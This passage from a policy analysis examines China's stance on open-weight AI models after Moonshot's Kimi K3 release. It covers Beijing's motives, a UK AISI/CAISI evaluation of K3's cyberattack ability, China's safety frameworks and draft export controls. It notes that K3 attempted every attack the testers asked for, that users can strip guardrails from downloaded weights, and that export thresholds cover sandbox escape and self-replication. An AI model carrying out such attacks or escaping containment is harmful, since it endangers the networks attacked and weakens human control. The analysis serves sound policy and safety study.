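Right after his call to prevent malicious use, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, which is Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls. This may be the most useful sentence in the speech for judging the shared-interest claim, because it limits what Xi had just endorsed: he accepted restrictions against misuse but rejected restrictions against rivals. An American negotiator could quote him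 in support of the former, but only by keeping export controls and other restrictions against rivals out of the discussion.

Official plans contain the same pairing. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The plan calls for open-source projects with international influence, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to count it when they assess teaching staff. The passage on security is more general. It calls for "categorized and graded management" and names opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias as risks. These are all ways a model can fail its user. The passage does not mention the risk that an attacker could misuse a model that works as intended.

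The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, published another plan on the day of Xi's speech. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives, which include sharing an open-source ecosystem and cooperating on AI safety governance. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, so official support for openness already comes with some supervision.

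### What Beijing gains from publication

Open models bring China several benefits, but some do not depend on publishing the newest and strongest model straight away, so they do not count fully towards *B* in the release test.

Chinese companies are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. They add that the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion. A company with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving its current customers. Three days after K3's launch, demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions, Scientific American reported.

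Once the weights are public, other companies, including American ones with plenty of chips, can serve the model on their own hardware. Webster notes that Moonshot seeks a share of those companies' revenue, which explains the $20 million clause in the licence. Moonshot could get some of the same relief by licensing the weights privately to a few large hosting firms. But it would have to trust those firms not to leak the weights, and it would lose the many smaller users who run the model themselves.

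Moonshot still has to train its own models, and publishing them does not directly ease that part of the shortage. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese developers respond by designing more efficient models. Many divide a model into specialised parts and use only a few for each piece of text. K3 has 896 parts and activates 16 at a time, less than 2%.

Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips and its programming system, CUDA, which makes it hard for customers to switch. Cheung and Wang argue that when a developer publishes its weights, Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run that model well. Moonshot chose a compact format for K3's weights partly for compatibility with many kinds of hardware. Supply is still a problem. Liang said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that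 production is limited. Helping chipmakers seems a weak reason to publish a dangerous model, because Moonshot could give Huawei the weights under contract.

Adoption abroad is easier to document. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the American 15.8%. Loke and Casper's more recent figure was 41%. Chinese models were also the starting point for 63% of the new modified models that people published there in September 2025. (Downloads are a poor guide to use, since one company may download a model repeatedly and another may download it once and serve millions of people.)

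Some of the adopters receive government money. Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest Japanese model at its launch in March 2026, received funding from Japan's national AI programme, and its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. But Rakuten did not need the latest Chinese model, since DeepSeek had released V3 fifteen months earlier, in December 2024. Beijing could probably hold back its companies' strongest models for some months and keep much of this influence, so long as no American company published a better model in the meantime.

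Foreign customers' distrust is harder to overcome with a delay. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company has to be open to enter the American market because people there will not accept a service run from China. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after seeing how famous openness had made DeepSeek. Cheung and Wang quote Li as evidence that companies have reasons to publish even without government pressure.

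Beijing also values independence from foreign providers. Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, argue that a domestic closed model keeps data in the country and under Chinese supervision, but that its supplier can still cut users off. The American export order of June 2026 had just shown how suddenly that can happen. Ministries and the armed forces do not need the weights to be published, however, because the state could require Moonshot to hand them over privately. Publication mainly benefits ordinary Chinese companies and users abroad.

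Finally, open models give China something to offer at the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding agreement was signed by 29 countries on the day Moonshot announced K3. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others. Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The consultancy Trivium China, in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), describes the planning ministry's eight points as WAICO's to-do list, although the plan never names WAICO.

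Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier to lend money to developing countries. WAICO mainly offers access to models instead. Zhang hopes countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, an approach he calls "using technology to carry rules".

Published weights are an odd basis for such influence, because a country can download K3 without joining WAICO. WAICO gives Beijing more leverage when it offers things it can ration. In his speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and promised 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system. A future model that only members could use would give Beijing more bargaining power than one that everyone already had. In the long run, WAICO could therefore give China a reason to restrict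 its models as easily as a reason to publish them.

Reputation does require publishing the best model quickly. K3 drew attention because it was nearly as good as the best closed models and anyone would soon be able to own a copy, not because it was especially cheap. Moonshot charged about as much for it as Anthropic did for its mid-range models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

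### What British and American testers found

Four days before K3's weights were released, the British AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on two kinds of task.

The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and it can earn partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be off limits. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at cyberattacks. But K3 never reached the final stage, while the leading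 models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If these flaws are a fair sample, K3's true rate of reaching that stage is unlikely to be above 9%, so bad luck does not explain the difference.

The second task was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute had earlier given to Mythos Preview. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

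UK AISI and CAISI judged K3 to be "significantly below" the American frontier, but they also concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Each test attempt used at most 100 million tokens. Even if Moonshot charged its highest rate, $15 per million, for every token, an attempt would cost at most $1,500, and all 22 at most $33,000. On a monitored network, though, repeated failures would probably set off alarms. One success in ten is also a very rough measurement, and the true rate could easily be a few per cent or 40%.

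K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. For someone without special access, the practical difference between K3 and its American rivals is therefore smaller than the difference in their scores, and K3 may be more useful for some requests.

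Because of how K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone. They did not test whether K3 could help with biological or chemical weapons.

K3 did better on general tests than on hacking tests. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness at hacking. If Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from American models, filters would have blocked many of the answers about attacks, leaving K3 less to learn from. If this guess is right, American filters also limit what a distilled Chinese model can do.

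### How far behind the open models are

People give different figures for China's lag partly because they measure different things. Liang's two-year figure refers to computing power. The six-month figure commonly quoted in Silicon Valley is a rough judgement about general ability. Epoch AI measures general ability more formally by combining scores from 39 benchmarks into one index. Meinhardt and colleagues found Chinese models catching up on that index in December 2025.

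In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The institute compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that had scored about the same, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and got as far on the 32-step simulation as a model from nearly seven months earlier. A full run of the simulation cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Anthropic models with similar results.

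Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the larger gap on the simulation as a sign that open models do not always generalise as well as closed ones. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. The institute was more cautious because it had used fewer simulations than short tasks and could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

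This method also looks only backwards, showing when closed models had the abilities that open models have now but not when open models will catch up with today's closed ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open developers will repeat them. K3's results are mixed evidence on that question. It completed the simulated attack about 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so, which suggests a lag of little more than three months. But it could not write any complete browser attacks, while the leading models succeeded about half the time.

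### Why Beijing did not intervene

Three weeks after the weights appeared, Webster offered several possible reasons why Beijing had allowed K3 and similar models. The evidence supports some of them better than others.

He thinks officials are confident, probably with good reason, that open models will not help dissidents organise against the Party. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity, the state monitors the platforms with large audiences, and developers train their models to observe some political limits. A determined user could remove those limits, just as he could remove refusals to write malware, but he would still have to spread his message on monitored platforms. The explanation is therefore convincing, but it only covers threats to Party control. It gives Beijing no reason to be relaxed about a foreign gang using them to attack Chinese hospitals.

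Webster's second explanation is that officials considered the extra cyber risk tolerable. The joint evaluation gives this some support, because GLM-5.2 was already available and K3 was a real but moderate improvement on it. Webster asks whether there are attackers who have the skill, computing power and desire to harm China and lack only a somewhat better model. There may not be many. Still, the average number of steps completed may understate the risk K3 added, because a criminal may gain nothing from attacks that stall at step 11 but could gain a lot if even a few reach the end.

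Officials could also rely on measures short of a ban, such as removing hazardous material from training data or teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. Webster mainly uses this to explain why Beijing might keep allowing open releases even if it became more worried. Such safeguards do not explain K3's release when it comes to cyberattacks, because the model attempted what the testers asked. Moonshot may have removed dangerous biological material from the training data, but its launch post does not mention doing so.

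One of Webster's explanations is that China can let the Americans encounter new dangers first, then block the next Chinese release or require a specific fix. In one respect this has already happened, because Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview's abilities in April, more than three months before Moonshot published K3, which gave Chinese officials time to decide whether they wanted a model like that in circulation.

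Waiting has two weaknesses. The time available is shrinking, at least for cyberattacks, and Beijing can use it only before a release. Beijing may also draw the wrong lesson from American experience, because American companies release their most dangerous models with filters or only to chosen customers. These companies can discover what a model is able to do, but not necessarily what happens when thousands of strangers have an unfiltered copy. The first evidence of that could come from a Chinese release.

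Webster is wary of asking why Beijing has not cracked down, because doing so assumes that Beijing should have wanted to. He compares this to the years American scholars spent asking why China had not become a democracy.

### Indifference or a judgement about K3

Beijing allowed K3's publication, but that doesn't show whether officials ignored the danger or considered it and judged the added risk too small to justify blocking the model.

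For cyberattacks, the second reading is more plausible. Officials had eleven days to stop the release, and for the last four they could read a public report that K3 was well behind the American frontier. A careful government could reasonably have allowed the release. But the city government was celebrating K3 five days before the report was published, and there is no public evidence that Chinese regulators had run comparable tests. For biological weapons there is even less evidence, because neither Moonshot's announcement nor the joint evaluation covered them.

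Some officials were already considering limits. Reuters reported on 7 July, nine days before Moonshot's announcement, that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang. At those meetings, officials suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This suggestion aims to keep Chinese technology from rivals, and would do little to stop a criminal from misusing a model its developer had chosen to publish.

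## Chinese official and legal thinking on dangerous open models

In September 2025, ten months before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a Chinese standards committee warned in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 that open models would make crime easier. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework is not binding, and China's main binding rules on generative AI do not cover the publication of weights. Several Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that would cover it.

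### Who wrote Framework 2.0

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over AI, data and the internet than any other Chinese regulator, guided work on the framework. Two bodies under the CAC published it: TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. The response centre organised the drafting, according to the official announcement translated by Geopolitechs in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

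The acknowledgements also list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, so the drafters knew the technology well. But Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, so at least one contributor stood to lose business under a strict rule on open releases.

### Three dangers and their remedies

The framework covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. It lists two problems with open models. Defects in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it proposes for these problems is to assess more carefully how flaws spread from open models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It hardly addresses misuse, because a criminal can retrain Qwen to write ransomware even if Qwen has no defects.

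The passage on weapons is more specific. The drafters fear that AI will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to extremists and terrorists, and they want developers to exclude sensitive material on these subjects from training data. Filtering the data this way helps even after a developer has published the weights. The drafters also name a route that filtering does not block, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. Someone with a private copy of the model can give it any documents he likes, but he would have to find the right ones first, so filtering would still slow him down.

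Geopolitechs notes that Framework 1.0, published in September 2024, already mentioned malicious actors who might use AI to learn about nuclear and biochemical weapons.

To prevent loss of control, the drafters want humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A company can build such a switch into a service it runs. But once thousands of people have their own copies of a model, each person can shut down only their own copy, and the developer can't shut down any of them.

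The framework also sets out five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", as SESEC explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely. These criteria suit a finished application better than a file of weights, which has no use or scale until somebody runs it. The same Qwen model could power a homework helper or help run an electricity grid, and would probably belong at a different level in each case. TC260 is turning the scheme into a national standard, whose title refers to grading AI applications. A rule on publishing weights would have to rely mainly on what the model can do.

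In September 2026, TC260 published the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface says that AI has sharply increased the automation and scale of cyberattacks, and that AI's growing ability to improve itself needs watching. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the new version calls for stronger management of open-source safety. He describes the framework as a benchmark that regulators may follow, though it is not mandatory.

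Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needed regular expert testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Poisoned data and backdoors mainly threaten people who use a model in good faith. Guardrail tests bear more directly on misuse, but they reveal little about a downloaded copy whose user has removed the guardrails.

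### Binding rules for public services

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The measures require these services to uphold socialist values and forbid content that divides the nation or spreads harmful information, as The Diplomat reported in 2024. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

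The supporting standards also cover political content. China finalised a national standard on the safety of training data in April 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, and its introduction mentions material unflattering to China.

A company could train a model that handles political questions as the censors wish and is also very good at breaking into computer networks. It could satisfy the content rules for its chatbot and also post the weights on Hugging Face, because posting a file on a site that China blocks does not offer a service to the Chinese public. A gang in another country that downloads the file and runs it privately does not offer one either. A Chinese start-up that builds a public app on the weights has to meet the requirements, but only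 for its app.

The gap is probably narrower in practice. Large Chinese developers usually run public services based on the same models they publish, so the CAC has reason to examine those models. A company that depends on the agency's goodwill would also find it hard to ignore a quiet request to delay a release. But the 2023 measures contain no procedure for blocking a release because the model could help someone make a weapon.

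Newer rules also focus on services. In July 2026, Chinese measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, such as virtual companions, took effect, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity.

Other rules give the state information about dangers without giving it a say over releases. Since 2025, Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Beijing also controls how companies and researchers disclose software flaws. Zhipu kept a public list of flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said they were already publicly known. It later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese officials may therefore know more about what these models can do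 than has been made public.

### A standard for releasing and reusing open models

A new technical standard could close part of the gap. Homeland Security News Wire, in its account of the events of July 2026, reports that the standards body TC260 had begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. TC260 normally publishes a draft for comment before finalizing a standard, and Chinese national standards can be either mandatory or recommended.

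A standard on release and reuse might also mostly require documentation of where the training data came from, which licence applies and who must fix a flaw. That would help limit the spread of defects, which Framework 2.0 already treats as something to assess. The standard would do much more to prevent misuse if it required developers to test a model's abilities in biology and hacking and barred them from publishing the weights of any model above a set level.

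### Chen Bing's tiers and Huang Li's list

Chinese legal scholars have gone further than the standards committee. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a May 2026 roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would give only a strictly controlled group limited access to it.

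Under this scheme, Kimi K3 would probably have counted as frontier technology, so officials would have had to assess it before release. They could still have let Moonshot publish it.

Huang Li proposes a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or that could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Among the Chinese proposals, this comes closest to a restriction aimed purely at misuse, because it would select models by their dangerous capabilities and apply to everyone, Chinese or foreign.

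Taken literally, though, Huang's test is too broad. Many ordinary coding models can find some software flaws, and Anthropic's tests after the June export order showed that Kimi K2.7 could write code to exploit one. A ban on every such model would cover much of what Chinese companies publish, including models that add little to what attackers already have. A workable list would need a threshold based on added risk, which Huang's criterion, as Cheung and Wang report it, does not include.

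Chen's scheme has a different weakness, because "bearing on national security" could mean almost anything. A regulator could use his strictest level to stop the release of a model that helps terrorists, or to keep a commercially valuable design away from American companies. His middle level openly mixes the two aims. Its security assessment could look for dangerous capabilities, while its export controls affect only transfers abroad. Cheung and Wang's own summary of the emerging approach confines the most sensitive models to domestic use. That would give a Chinese criminal easier access than a foreign hospital, and it sounds more like a restriction against rivals than Chen's wording does.

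By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the logic of tiered control to ordinary readers. Cheung and Wang cite a version of this explanation dated 27 July. Moonshot published K3's weights that same day, ten days after Xi praised open source while warning against malicious use.

### Which authors are close to power

Of these texts, the framework is the closest to the centre of government, because the CAC guided it. The CAC's own data and technology support centre helped draft version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). But the framework also offers the weakest remedy for open-model misuse, and the people who make the boldest proposals have the least authority to carry them out.

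Chen spoke at an event held by a national court, which suggests that judges wanted to hear about the subject. But that court handles intellectual property cases and does not decide which models companies may release. The state helped fund Huang's research through a major project of the National Social Science Fund, but does not necessarily agree with it. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another supporter of tiered rules, led the group that drafted a Model Law on AI. Neither the legislature nor the cabinet commissioned the draft, and its full title describes it as an expert draft for suggestions.

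When Framework 2.0 appeared, Geopolitechs judged that academic debate had had limited influence on policy and that the government had grown more cautious about new binding laws. The CCTV account is therefore more interesting than another journal article, because its writers would be unlikely to popularise an idea that the leadership disliked. But they can explain an approach to the public long before officials adopt it, or even if officials never do.

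In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London to discuss AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) summarises their joint statement, which warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. The scientists were speaking mainly for themselves, so the statement does not commit the Chinese government to anything, but it shows that leading Chinese scientists take the danger to third parties seriously.

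### What "security" covers

Two countries can both worry about "security" and mean different things by it. Cheung and Wang describe an official Chinese view that national security includes sovereignty and economic development. At the court roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", but he also worried about losing track of modified copies. In his view, then, an open model can both protect and endanger China's security.

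Framework 3.0 is similarly broad. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that it includes the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss, along with "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity, and illegal content that threatens state ideology. One clause lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. By that definition, American chip controls make AI less safe, and a Chinese official could defend open models as a safety measure because they weaken the effect of those controls.

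Public safety and regime security still overlap where weapons are concerned. The Party has its own reasons to fear a terrorist with a pathogen or a gang that can shut down a power station. Sheehan and Singer similarly argue that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. An American negotiator doesn't need Beijing to care about public safety for its own sake if Beijing wants to keep the same capabilities away from the same people.

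Beijing's priorities are a bigger problem. Sheehan and Singer say that controlling political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect this to continue. They also judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, both in what it says and in what it does. A year later, the principles of Framework 3.0 still listed innovation and development as the first priority. By 2026, Chinese chatbot companies had legal duties concerning political speech but were only advised to keep weapons knowledge out of their training data.

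### Are these documents written for foreigners?

Some evidence supports the sceptical view that the frameworks are merely diplomacy. Framework 2.0 describes the first version as a way to promote consensus among governments, and TC260 issued all three versions with English translations. An expert quoted by China Daily presented version 2.0 as part of China's alignment with international norms. The day after version 3.0 appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about warnings from the American AI industry, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To* (2026).

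Another Chinese report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), examines how terrorists and criminal groups could misuse AI. It grew out of talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, and includes a chapter on whether China and the United States can curb such misuse.

The timing of the frameworks is weaker evidence than it seems. OhmyNews points out that version 3.0 came out before Xi's September 2026 summit with Trump, but TC260 has published a version during China's national cybersecurity week every September since 2024, whether or not there was a summit. In 2025 the UN General Assembly met the week after cybersecurity week, but China used the UN meetings to launch a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 is mainly for a domestic audience.

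The follow-up work by Chinese institutions suggests that the frameworks are meant for domestic use and not only to impress foreigners. Four months after the first version, TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write the standard on grading risks. In January 2026 it circulated a draft guide to using AI safely, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. Its drafters included two of China's largest state banks, data centres under the health, education and emergency ministries, and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud.

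However, that work has mostly concerned labels, applications and data quality. The domestic record is good evidence that Chinese officials take the frameworks seriously as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they mean to act on the sentence about criminals and malicious models. The new standard on open releases would be stronger evidence if TC260 included a limit on dangerous capabilities and regulators made it binding.

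## China's draft export controls on advanced models

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) released a draft export control, the closest the country has come to a binding rule on publishing model weights. News had leaked three months earlier that the ministry was discussing limits with China's leading developers.

### The meetings in July

Reuters reported in July that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) to discuss limiting foreign access to their models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the talks covered limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. Two also said officials were still debating the scope and might apply the limits only to future models. Reuters could not find out whether or when the limits would take effect.

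Webster quotes the key passages in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* He thought this would make sense as a first step towards restricting open releases, but did not find it conclusive. He thought officials might be considering making developers either train some limits into a model before publishing it or keep the strongest version closed.

Moonshot published Kimi K3 about three weeks later, so the talks had not stopped open releases. The draft rule that followed would require developers to get a licence before publishing a model, but would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models online. It did neither of the things Webster had suggested.

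### A draft and a duty already in force

On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48. It contains a proposal, which has no legal force yet, and a registration duty, which took effect that day. Much of the confusion about the announcement comes from mixing up the two.

The proposal would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China has kept since 2001. According to MOFCOM's explanation of an earlier revision, in July 2025, companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and may export anything else without one if they register the contract. The catalogue is based on China's foreign trade law and is separate from its controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures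 Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Past revisions of the catalogue have mostly protected industries in which China leads. The July 2025 revision added methods for making battery cathodes, and CSET, which translated the catalogue, took this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

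Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts 6 bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries. The public could send comments to MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the announcement as a consultation draft, and no final text had appeared by the next day.

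Registration is already compulsory for all 40 technologies and will be until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity take control of it. MOFCOM can require registration in other situations by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The company reports the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and approximate value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

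Companies must inform the government by registering, but they do not have to wait for a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects refers to open releases and to code shared within a corporate group. But the situations listed in the announcement do not include publication, and Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled.

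The rule on foreign control has a clearer origin. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing later used a security review to have the deal reversed. If the draft takes effect, officials could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence, even if the company had already moved abroad.

### What the draft would ban

The entry that matters most for the shared-interest claim covers AI that generates malicious code, adapts it to get past defences, or produces variants that detection software will miss. Akin reports that the ban applies to technology that meets performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, adds that the thresholds include success at escaping sandboxes (sealed test environments) and self-replicating. The drafters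 were apparently worried about losing control of AI as well as criminals.

This ban clearly covers a purpose-built malware generator, but it is much less clear whether it covers a general model that is very good at the same work. If a Chinese developer built an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview and officials treated it as malicious-code technology, the developer could not publish the weights. This would be close to the restriction that Loke and Casper want. If officials apply the ban only to products designed for attack, it will barely affect the models in this dispute.

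The neighbouring entry makes the narrower reading more worrying. It would require only a licence for AI that helps find software flaws, presumably because defenders use it too. Colville describes this entry as covering systems that can exploit flaws as well as detect them, so a Chinese equivalent of Mythos could fall into either category. The difference is very large, because developers who openly publish technology that needs a licence are promised one automatically.

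Other bans mainly protect secrets. One covers models trained on "core data" and offered as a service. Colville describes core data as data whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or the public interest. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the ban can apply even if the data never leaves China. This makes sense because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to a user who asks the right question. Another ban covers high-performance agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software) if they are made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from such an agent about the operations it was built for.

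The draft would also ban exports of highly accurate systems for detecting fake content when they are used to protect China's cross-border data. Someone who has such a system can presumably keep adjusting a forgery until the system no longer detects it.

None of the AI entries that Akin lists mentions biological or chemical weapons. The draft covers pathogens under biomedicine, where it would ban the export of techniques for altering a pathogen's genes to give it new abilities, and for growing it through successive generations to bring out chosen traits. The exceptions to the other biomedical bans would not apply to these techniques, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). So a Chinese laboratory could not export these techniques, but a model that could guide a novice through them would need a licence only if it met some other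 test, such as size.

### Three ways to count as an advanced model

The most disputed entry would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. The entry would cover any model that used at least 10^26 FLOP of training computation, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten.

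The Straits Times described the parameter test as applying to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, but the two are separate entries in the draft. A model trained on important data can need a licence whatever its size, unless the data was lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer met several further conditions. A model of three trillion parameters would need a licence even if its developer had trained it entirely on public web pages.

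The FLOP threshold is the figure that the American AI Diffusion rule used, and at present it catches nobody in China. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Computation depends on how much of a model is active at a time, which in many Chinese models, as in Kimi K3, is only a small part. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, it needs

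6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about a seventh of the threshold. If the same model used all its parameters all the time, it would need about 6.7 × 10^26 and be far over.

The draft therefore relies on the parameter test to identify models that the FLOP test can't. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models that had reached two trillion parameters by October: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu had not reached that size, but their next models may. Alibaba has announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the paperwork by stopping at 1.9 trillion, and would probably lose little.

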